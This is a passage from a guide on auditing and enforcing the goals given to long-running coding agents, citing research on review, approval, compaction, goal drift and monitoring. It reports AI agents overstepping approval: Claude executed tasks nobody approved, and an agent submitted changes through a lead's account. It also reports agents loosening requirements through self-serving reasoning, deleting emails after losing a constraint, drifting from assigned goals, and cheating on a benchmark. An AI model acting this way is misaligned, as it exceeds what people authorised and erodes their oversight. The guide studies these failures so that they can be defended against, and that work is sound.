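Explanations seem to help somewhat. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that people judged plans more accurately when the model explained them, though their trust barely changed. A reviewer's trust in a goal is therefore a poor guide to its quality, so the reviewer should answer narrower questions instead. The best-tested way of choosing those questions comes from code generation.

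### TiCoder: asking about the cases where programs disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that asks a programmer whether particular results would be right. Suppose the programmer wants a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't settle whether the function should accept aa_bb_cc, and a language model will write some programs that accept it and others that don't.

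TiCoder works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the programmer the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The programmer answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function needn't handle that input. In one version, the programmer supplies the correct output instead.
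5. TiCoder discards every program that contradicts the answer, then returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

It then returns the approved tests and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass. To choose a test, it counts the programs that pass it (G⁺) and those that fail it (G⁻), and calculates

score = min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻).

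If five of ten programs pass a test, the test scores 1, and either answer eliminates five programs. If nine pass, the test scores 1/9, and the answer will probably eliminate only one.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people. Most were PhD students and the others worked at Microsoft, although Lahiri's later summary describes all of them as professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among five candidates. The first assistant only showed the five programs. The second also asked whether each of two tests should pass, and the third gave the inputs of the same tests and asked for the outputs. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that contradicted the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

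| | All five programs | Pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, but the rise to 64 percent and the differences in time were not. Having fewer programs to choose from can explain only a small part of the improvement, because a random pick would be right one time in five with the full set and one time in three or four with the reduced set. The tests also gave people something concrete to reason about. Participants without tests had trouble even asking what a task meant until they had made up an example.

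People were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder throw away every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues want people to be able to skip a question. They also suspect that some participants would have accepted 3 if they had seen it in a test. But on another task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, everyone rejected them, so participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

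A few questions may be enough. On one benchmark, with a simulated user who never made mistakes, GPT-4's first-choice program was correct for 67 percent of problems without any questions, 82 percent after one question and 84 percent after five.

To use the idea in a goal audit, the user can ask a second model for several readings of the draft and then for outcomes on which those readings disagree. The reviewer marks each outcome as acceptable, unacceptable or unknown before finding out whether the draft allows it. For the improved draft in the invented invoice case, the outcomes could include these:

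- The import ends at 6:58, but the last invoices appear at 7:04. The reviewer rejects this.
- The bank sends the same file twice, and each customer gets one invoice. The reviewer accepts this.
- The bank changes its date format, the import rejects 20,000 rows, and the staff see the remaining invoices on time. The reviewer doesn't know, and asks the finance staff.

This has worked with short functions and 15 people, but nobody has shown that it works as well for a goal that covers a night's work. TiCoder also gives a score of 0 to any test on which all the programs agree, so it ranks that test last even if all the programs are wrong. Similarly, if every reading of the invoice goal treated the staging file as typical, examples chosen because the readings disagree about them would not reveal the mistake. The reviewer should therefore add a few examples that don't come from the model, such as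 what happened on the last three mornings when the invoices were late.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve things constantly stop reading them closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97 percent of the permission prompts they saw. It also describes a test in which 1,053 people caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the share fell from 17 to 5 percent as the session went on.

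However, users rejected 39 percent of plans. This is encouraging for goal audits because a goal, like a plan, comes up once, before the work, when the user still has a clear idea of what they want. But the rejection rate doesn't prove that people review plans well, since a user may reject a plan because it is a first draft and still overlook its worst fault. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how badly people review permission prompts, because it was arguing for letting a classifier handle most of them.

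Careful reviewers get tired too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often. The survey can't show why, but heavy users might both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

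Part of the problem is that prompts don't always show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command whose effects weren't clear from the prompt. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking set-up script also allows whatever code it contains to run. A goal can also have effects that aren't obvious from its wording. In the invented case, the harmless-sounding clause "nothing outside src/import changes" also prevents the agent from adding a warning for mornings when the file is late. The reviewer needs to see that consequence next to the clause.

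Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. The number of line-specific comments per review fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest tenths of reviews. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved because the agents' code had improved.

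Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers. Auditing fewer goals would also help. A team that puts every small task through all eight steps will soon stop checking carefully, so it should save the full procedure for runs that could do real damage.

### What counts as approval

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow in which the user had to approve every stage of Claude Code's work in words, from the first decision to the task list. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. While revising a book, Claude asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The user replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." Claude treated this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the already approved list.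 A reviewing model flagged that nobody had approved the new tasks. Claude edited them and sent them off within two minutes without asking anyone. The user later had the replacement undone.

An unclear reply should count as a refusal. It also matters who gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up in which 71 of 263 code changes had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

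The approval record should include the exact text of the goal, the date, the names of the people who approved it, their decisions on obstacles and conflicts, and the questions they knowingly left open. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the agent or the user later changes the goal's text, the approval no longer applies.

Where possible, the software that runs the agent should enforce the limits from the seventh step. Abdo and Brom also cite a study of scientific software in which loops exceeded limits that appeared only in the prompt. One loop reached 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

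### Choosing a reviewer

Lahiri argues that only the user can finally confirm that a specification is right, since the intent exists only in the user's head. The user's review is therefore necessary, but it is often not sufficient. The user may have agreed to mistakes during the interview, and other people affected by the work may want things that the user doesn't know about.

A domain expert can notice what is missing from a text that reads well. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude reliably caught the well-known kinds of bug, but it missed the one in a function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five attempts, it flagged an assumption about sorting and declared the function correct. An extension to four models from three families found detection rates from 0 to 100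 percent, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. A second company's model therefore doesn't replace someone who knows how the rate ought to work or, in the invented case, what the auditor uses the log for.

Another model is still worth using as a reviewer, because it is quick and doesn't tire. In a pilot by Xu and Chen (2026), *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, a model from a different provider reviewed an agent's finished work 20 times and made a substantial finding in eight of those reviews. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. They also found that the review software had counted a review as successful when the reviewer received only part of the text, and again when the reviewer's program had ended with an error. Before relying on a report that finds no problems, the user should check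 that the model read the whole goal.

Reviewers rarely return a clean report. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on all of them leads to needless complexity. Abdo and Brom told their reviewing model that finding no defects was legitimate and would be the usual result, but only five of its 111 reports were clean, and the rest listed 508 findings. In 15 of 20 first reviews, it reported at least one fault serious enough to block the work. Many of these blocking findings are ones a goal audit should look for, such as unproven technical claims, subjective criteria for success and checks that nobody could run as written. But Abdo and Brom didn't establish how many of the findings were real defects, so the high rate of blocked drafts could be due to poor drafts, a reviewer that flags too much, or both.

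The user can make false alarms easier to dismiss by requiring a failure scenario for every finding. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), the developers built the catalogue with Claude Code and then had Codex review it adversarially in a fresh session. For each finding, Codex reported the problem, a concrete way it could cause a failure, and a correction. The user can then ask whether each scenario could really happen, the same test that rules out impossible obstacles. After the corrections, a second review found further problems.

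Once a review reports no blocking findings, another is probably worthwhile only after a substantial change. In Abdo and Brom's projects, 30 repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking findings, and six of them reported a blocking problem in the revised text. Those 30 reviews used about half of the reviewer's tokens in the projects with full records. The agent should also keep its own commentary out of the review request. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, it had added text such as summaries of earlier findings or claims to have fixed them, which could influence a reviewer meant to judge the text independently.

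For an important run, it is best if the user first writes down the purpose, and a second model then reads the draft goal and writes scenarios and questions about the parts that seem doubtful. Experts answer the questions in their own field, and the user makes the final decision. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* uses a simpler version of this process, in which Codex writes a specification, a second model reviews it, and the developer passes back only the suggestions that seem useful. For a small task, review by the user alone is enough.

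### A full audit or a short trial run

A good argument against long audits is that people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want, and an agent can produce a first result in minutes. For changes that span thousands of files, Anthropic recommends trying two or three files and adjusting the prompt based on what goes wrong before running the full set. It also advises skipping the plan if the user could describe the change in one sentence.

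A trial can also expose faults in the completion check, because someone reading a test may not notice that it is too strict until a reasonable program fails it. *E2E-SWE* used both review and trials. Reviewing agents first read the specification and the tests. Coding agents then attempted each task, and a reviewer examined every failed test to decide whether the code had broken a stated requirement or the test had rejected acceptable work.

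But a trial reveals only what happens during it. In the invented invoice case, half an hour's work and one timing with a 200,000-row file would show that the import was too slow. It wouldn't show that the bank sometimes sends a file twice, or that the auditor needs a log, unless one of those came up. The trial is better for finding wrong estimates and results that look wrong on sight, while the audit is more likely to uncover rare circumstances and the needs of people who aren't present.

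The balance depends on what a mistake would cost:

- *Reversible work*, such as a prototype on a separate branch. The user can state the purpose, check the draft against it, make sure the completion check measures something, and start. Early feedback will do the rest.
- *Costly work*, such as a migration that takes days. A full audit comes first, followed by a trial on a small part, because a wrong goal wastes the whole run.
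- *Safety-critical or irreversible work*, such as sending payments or deleting records. The audit needs a domain expert, the trial should use a copy of the system, and a person should approve each irreversible action. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Users can misjudge which work is reversible. Claude Code saves checkpoints that users can return to, but these cover only changes made with its file-editing tools. If Claude runs a command that empties a database table, returning to a checkpoint won't restore the data. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, over half of the answers were that the agents' work should be bounded, observable or reversible.

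### The invoice goal after its audit

The table follows the invented invoice goal through the audit. The last column, read top to bottom, is the text the agent receives.

| Original goal | Audit record | Revised goal |
|---|---|---|
| No purpose stated | Step 1: the reviewer wrote down the purpose before opening the draft | The purpose is for the finance staff to have correct invoices on screen at 7:00. |
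| The 50,000-row staging file imports in under 5 minutes | Steps 2 and 5: the real file has 200,000 rows. Operations confirmed that the test server is as fast as the production server | A 200,000-row file imports in at most 12 minutes on the test server. |
| All tests in tests/import pass | Step 5: the tests accept a set with missing invoices. Finance will compare a sample with the bank's records after the run | All tests in tests/import pass, and every invoice matches the old import's output for the same file. |
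| Nothing on repeated files | Steps 4 and 6: the bank confirmed that it sometimes resends a file | The import refuses a file it has already processed and ends with an error. |
| Nothing on rejected rows | Step 6: the auditor needs every rejected row in the log, but agreed to wait until 7:30 | Invoices come first. The import then logs every rejected row by 7:30. |
| Nothing outside src/import changes | Step 2: the user confirmed that this protects other teams' code | Nothing outside src/import changes. |
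| No assumptions stated | Steps 3 and 6: operations moved the backup to 8:00 and will warn finance when the file is late. Finance will watch a screen on the first morning | Assume that the complete file arrives by 6:45, the import starts within 1 minute, no backup runs before 8:00, and the screens show invoices within 2 minutes after they are ready. Report the screens as unverified. |
| No limits stated | Step 7: the user allowed one night and no access to live data | Work only on copies of the data. Stop and report after 8 hours, or sooner if 12 minutes proves impossible within these limits. |

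The user, the head of finance and the auditor then approve this exact text, which completes the eighth step. Most of the additions depend on people who weren't in the interview. Moving the backup and refusing repeated files bring the estimated success rate to 98 percent of mornings, the minimum finance will accept, and late files account for the other 2 percent.

The clause about the log was new, so the reviewer checked it again. If the invoices are ready at 6:58, the import has 32 minutes for logging, enough for 38,400 rejected rows. The auditor decided that a morning with more rejected rows than that would be an emergency anyway, and the record lists this case as a known exception.

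### What reading the text cannot show

A reviewer can confirm that the revised goal asks for the right thing, but not that the agent will do it. When Fakhoury and colleagues put all of a problem's validation tests into GPT-4's prompt and told it to write a program that passed them, its first attempt was still wrong on about 19 percent of the problems in one benchmark. The tests were an exact and correct standard, and each function was only a few lines long. Newer models follow instructions better, but they also work for hours on much larger tasks, which gives them many more chances to depart from the written goal.

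The reviewer also can't tell from the text whether 12 minutes is achievable, or how the agent will behave if it isn't. The agent might stop and report, as the goal requires, or it might decide that a slightly smaller test file is close enough. To find out, someone has to check the agent's actions against the approved text during the run.

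## Keeping the approved goal in force during the run

After the user, the head of finance and the auditor approve the invented invoice goal, the agent works on it for up to eight hours without them. During that time, the agent can depart from the approved goal even if nobody edits the text. It can reason its way to a looser reading of a clause, lose a clause when a summary replaces the conversation, or describe part of the work in different words when passing it to another agent. If the agent has permission to rewrite the text, it can also change the goal itself.

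### How an agent settles for less than the goal requires

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) describes agents that think of a way to meet a requirement, then choose an approach that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this *specification satisficing*, after economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough.

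Their definition builds on Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument. Let D be the task description and r a requirement in it. Let B be the agent's own premises when it commits to a choice, which include what it took from D and whatever it has concluded since. The agent satisfices on r if three conditions hold:

- It considers a choice that meets r, given D.
- It commits to another choice it has considered, which doesn't meet r, given D.
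- It accepts that second choice, because the choice does meet r, given B.

So B must contain a premise that doesn't follow from D, and that premise is the agent's reason. An agent isn't satisficing if it never thought of the right option or if it believes it is breaking the requirement.

In one example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into typed objects. When some fields of a record fail to convert, the new feature should keep the fields that converted and list the ones that failed. A method called refine should then fix the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted.

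The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. But a failed field that the new data didn't cover would then lose its original error, which the agent wanted to keep even though the task didn't ask for that. So it decided to merge the new data with the whole original record, which allowed new data to overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it took "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still be in the result. The code failed two of 69 tests.

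Wang and Zhang distinguish four kinds of reason. All four could arise in the invented invoice case:

| Reason | The agent's premise | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement can be read another way | "Imports" means loading the rows, so the 12 minutes needn't include producing the invoices |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers won't arise | The bank rarely resends a file, so the import needn't check for one |
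| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | The invoice totals match the old import's, so the individual invoices needn't |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement and can give way | The old import accepted repeated files, so matching its output rules out refusing them |

### SatisFix and the advisor role

Asking the agent to look for mistakes in its plan doesn't help much, because it still accepts the premise that made departing from a requirement seem acceptable. Wang and Zhang's procedure, SatisFix, begins by sending the agent a request for advice just before it writes code. The request appears to come from the people who maintain the task description and may revise it. The agent is asked to list each requirement it concluded it could handle differently from what the text states, along with its choice and its reason. It can report a choice without regarding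 it as a mistake.

The next message tells the agent that the first one didn't come from the maintainers and that the task hasn't changed. The agent must then list the alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check it against the task description and the code, without deciding yet. The last message tells it to carry out the plan, settle each choice and finish the work. In the cattrs case, the agent reread the requirement and wrote code that left the good fields alone and kept the old error. This code passed all 69 tests, so the compromise had been unnecessary.

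With GPT-5.6 Luna, SatisFix raised the share of DeepSWE tasks that the agent solved from 44.25 to 50.22 percent, averaged over four runs. The best of three established self-correction methods reached 46.24 percent. With two other models, SatisFix raised the share by about 4 and 5.5 percentage points. It increased the cost of each task by about 39 percent with Luna.

The advisor role seems to matter most. In single runs with Luna, the agent solved 56 tasks with the full procedure and 54 when it made the report but skipped the reconsideration. When Wang and Zhang asked for the same report without the advisor role, it solved 49, the same number as with no help. Results vary by about three tasks from run to run, so the difference between 56 and 54 means little. The drop to 49 is more convincing, though it also comes from one run.

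Luna reported satisficing, or leaning towards it, in 61 of the 113 tasks. Nearly all the improvement was in those tasks, which fits Wang and Zhang's explanation of why the procedure works. But DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse with SatisFix on the 36 tasks where it reported three or more satisficing choices, solving 44.4 percent of them, compared with 54.2 percent without it. Reopening many choices at once may help less when the agent has built its whole plan on them.

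The agent had no part in writing any of these task descriptions, so it is an inference that SatisFix would also help with a goal the agent drafted itself. SatisFix would also hold the agent only to the goal as written, so with the first invoice draft it would have held the agent to the 50,000-row file. And because SatisFix is applied once, before any code exists, it misses choices the agent makes later in the run. The user could ask for the same report at each milestone, and the request would be truthful because the user may in fact revise the goal.

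### What a summary of the conversation leaves out

A run of several hours can produce more text than a model can read at once. When that happens, the program that runs the agent has a model summarise the conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. Codex does it automatically on longer tasks. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex then warns the user that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

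Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what the summaries lose. On one benchmark, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41. Each summary drew on the previous one, so lost rules were not restored. The models left out rules even though they were explicitly asked to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

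The agents' scores on this benchmark hardly depended on how often compaction happened. An agent can usually finish the job because it can reread its files to see what it has built. But the files don't contain the rules, so an agent could pass a completion check that measures only the finished program even after losing a rule. Salle and colleagues found no evidence that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

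They also examined 44 real sessions with Claude Code. The summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the users' feature requirements, but 35.9 percent of their instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone. In the invented invoice goal, a summary would be most likely to drop clauses like "Nothing outside src/import changes" and "Work only on copies of the data."

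Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* how such a loss can change what an agent does. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

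The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the next message restated the constraint. Restating a constraint therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. Wang and colleagues also built an extractor that stores the user's constraints separately and adds them to each summary. In their wider tests, the extractor preserved over 90 percent of constraints, while ordinary summaries kept an average of 17 percent.

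A summary can also alter a clause without dropping it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's position in another voice, which can change which points seem settled and how much caution seems warranted. In the invented case, "12 minutes looks feasible, but only the small file has been timed" could become "the 12-minute target is feasible". Saving the old conversation to a file only partly solves this, because an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it. The program should instead give the agent the exact approved text again after every summary.

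### Subtasks in altered words

An agent can avoid some compaction by giving parts of the work to other agents, each of which starts with an empty context. Salle and colleagues leave the question of whether this is better than summarising to future work. However, the first agent has to write instructions for each handover.

Suppose, in the invented case, that the main agent delegates the clause "The import refuses a file it has already processed and ends with an error" by telling the second agent to "skip transactions that have already been imported". The second agent does so, and a resent file produces no duplicate invoices, but it produces no error either, so nobody learns that the bank sent it twice. Worse, if a customer makes two identical purchases on the same day, the import may treat the second as a repeat and never invoice it.

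The main agent has in effect refined the goal into subgoals, so the subtasks together must be enough to achieve the approved goal, which is the completeness condition from KAOS. The simplest protection is to send the full approved text with every subtask and test the combined result against that text. Checking each subtask only against its own instructions would miss the change to the goal.

### Goal drift in controlled experiments

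Experiments on goal drift test whether a model keeps to a goal when its surroundings favour another one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal, without ordering the model to change. The researchers measured the share of the budget that each model invested in line with its goal:

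drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

A model that went from 80 to 60 percent would score 0.2. When the instructions stated only that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Their scores fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the models should ignore emissions.

In another test, the models pursued the competing goal as a temporary step and then had to return to their original goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they tended to drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on course after 64. The models were worse at selling the investments left from the temporary phase than at choosing new ones.

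When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They suspect that models imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions, though the evidence is only suggestive. After spending four hours tuning the import on the 50,000-row file because it is quicker to run, the coding agent in the invented case might likewise keep tuning for that file when it should have returned to the larger one.

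Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when those models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that takes over half-finished work may therefore do better with the approved goal text and the current files than with the previous agent's whole conversation.

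*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on code. Agents completed 12 tasks in a row under a rule in the project's instruction file, while comments in the code gave reasons to break it. In a payment service, for example, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check, and the comments called for checking every login again. A judging model found that GPT-5 mini planned no violations at the first task but planned them in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule.

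The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, and many users would welcome an extra login check. But the models had followed a comment in a file instead of an explicit instruction, and a check during the first hour would have missed this. The codebases were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two values. The results show that drift can build up over a run, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

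### How often agents depart from instructions in ordinary work

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on developers' daily use of a coding agent at Meta. A language model classified about 42,800 recorded sessions, labeling 15.95 percent as containing failures to follow instructions and 6.62 percent as containing unrequested changes. Nanda and colleagues call both problems *specification drift*.

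The first category is broad because it includes overlong explanations as well as ignored constraints. The researchers required the classifier to be right in at least 80 percent of the cases it flagged, so up to a fifth of those cases may be false alarms. The agent failed to follow instructions in 13.19 percent of sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.69 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a system called Wink, a second model reads the record of the agent's work every few steps and inserts a correction if it finds a problem. In one session, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code without it. Wink inserted a reminder of the instruction, and the agent then used the tool. Among sessions that needed only one correction for specification drift, the agent recovered in 87.83 percent, according to a model that judged the following 15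 steps. That figure leaves out sessions that needed several corrections, and some of the agents might have recovered without help. Better evidence comes from a 15-day comparison on live traffic, in which developers had to intervene significantly less often when Wink was on.

These developers were usually there to correct the agent. An observer like Wink could be more useful during an overnight run, when nobody is watching. It should receive the approved goal directly, because if it read only the agent's summaries, it could miss the same clauses the agent did.

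### Whether a model's internal goal matches the written one

The experiments so far judge models by their behaviour. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) instead looked for something inside a model that corresponds to the goal it was given. They studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it wrote short programs from lists of two to four subtasks. They identified 122 attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, whose combined output represents the next subtask. Three tokens before the model began the code for a subtask, they could turn that output into an at least partly correct description of that subtask about 90 percent of the time.

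The model appears to keep returning to the task description, comparing it with the code written so far, and working on whatever is missing, rather than storing the goal once and carrying it forward. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same finished subtasks but a different next one. They then made a larger set of 250 heads read from the other prompt's task description. The model wrote code for the other prompt's subtask about 94 percent of the time.

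If agents on long runs work the same way, their behaviour depends heavily on the text in their context at each step. This would help explain why a clause can stop working once a summary omits it. But the experiment used short tasks and mainly one older model, and it didn't involve compaction. It also can't rule out that a model has some further aim that its instructions don't mention. A model can also read a clause correctly without following it, as the cattrs agent did when it noted that its choice was arguably not "preserving" anything.

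A user can also ask the agent what its goal is. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. But several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested could identify the right goal and still didn't fully pursue it. So a wrong answer is a good reason to stop the run, but a right answer is only weak evidence that the agent is still pursuing the approved goal.

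### Who may create, edit or close a goal

According to erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation*, Codex stores the goal in a database, so summarising the conversation doesn't change the stored text, and the model can look it up with a tool. The model can only set a goal's status to complete or blocked, according to 60ke, and only the user or the system can pause it. OpenAI's documentation describes controls in the user's interface for pausing, resuming, editing or clearing a goal.

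LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, is stricter with its own coding agent. The agent can use *update_goal* to report that it is blocked or to attach evidence that it has finished, but LangChain instructs it not to create, pause, resume, clear or replace a goal. The goal closes only after a separate grading step finds that the work satisfies it.

Limits like these make it harder for an agent to rewrite its goal to fit what it has built, but they don't protect the files the goal refers to. If a goal requires the software to meet "all acceptance criteria in the design document", an agent that can edit the document can change its goal without touching the stored text. The same applies to tests, comparison scripts and sample data. The user can copy the criteria into the goal and make the other files read-only. In the invented invoice case, the goal already forbids changes outside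 src/import. A summary can omit that clause, but file permissions would still apply.

### When the run needs fresh approval

The reviewers approved the text of the invoice goal because, together with certain facts, it would give the finance staff their invoices at 7:00. Zave and Jackson write this as K, S ⊢ R, where K is the facts, S is the goal and R is what people want. The run needs fresh approval if any of the facts in K turn out to be false, if the agent needs to change S, or if people now want something other than R. The agent doesn't need approval to choose how it meets the goal, such as inserting rows in batches. If it asked about every such choice, the reviewers would soon stop reading the questions.

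Suppose that, during the run in the invented case, the bank tells operations its files will double to 400,000 rows from the next morning. If import time grows in proportion to file size, an import that just meets the 12-minute limit would take 24 minutes. It would run from 6:46 to 7:10, and the invoices would be on the screens by 7:12.

The completion check uses 200,000 rows, so the agent could still satisfy every clause and would have no reason to report itself as blocked. The written goal therefore needs an explicit rule, such as "Stop and report if the production file will have more than 200,000 rows". The agent also shouldn't double the number in the goal and carry on, because making the import twice as fast may be impossible within src/import, and the finance staff might prefer to ask the bank for an earlier file.

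Somebody also has to tell the agent about the change. The agent has no access to live data, so it can't count the rows in the real file. Before leaving, the user can go through the assumptions and arrange for a person or a small script to watch each one and pause the run if it fails. These invented events would all call for a fresh decision:

| Event during the run | What has changed | Who should decide |
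|---|---|---|
| The production file doubles in size | A fact that the 12-minute limit relied on | The user and the head of finance |
| Operations has to move the backup to 6:30 | An assumption in the goal | Operations and the head of finance |
| The agent finds that it must edit the program that launches the import | The limits on what it may change | The user and the team that owns the program |
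| The agent wants to read "refuses a file" as "gives a warning" | The meaning of a clause | The user and the head of finance |
| A colleague changes the tests or the old import | The standard for judging the work | The user |

The fourth event is specification satisficing that the agent has reported in time. Wang and Zhang's definition suggests that if the agent's choice meets a clause only by relying on a premise that the approved text doesn't support, the agent should ask. While it waits, it can continue with work that the answer won't affect.

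After the user approves a new goal, the agent also has to act on it. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in their instructions to lowering emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The user should therefore announce the change or, better, start a fresh session with the newly approved text and the current files. If the user has paused the old goal, it shouldn't restart by accident, because according to *Goal Mode* (2026), Codex keeps a paused goal paused until the user resumes it, even if the user reopens the session.
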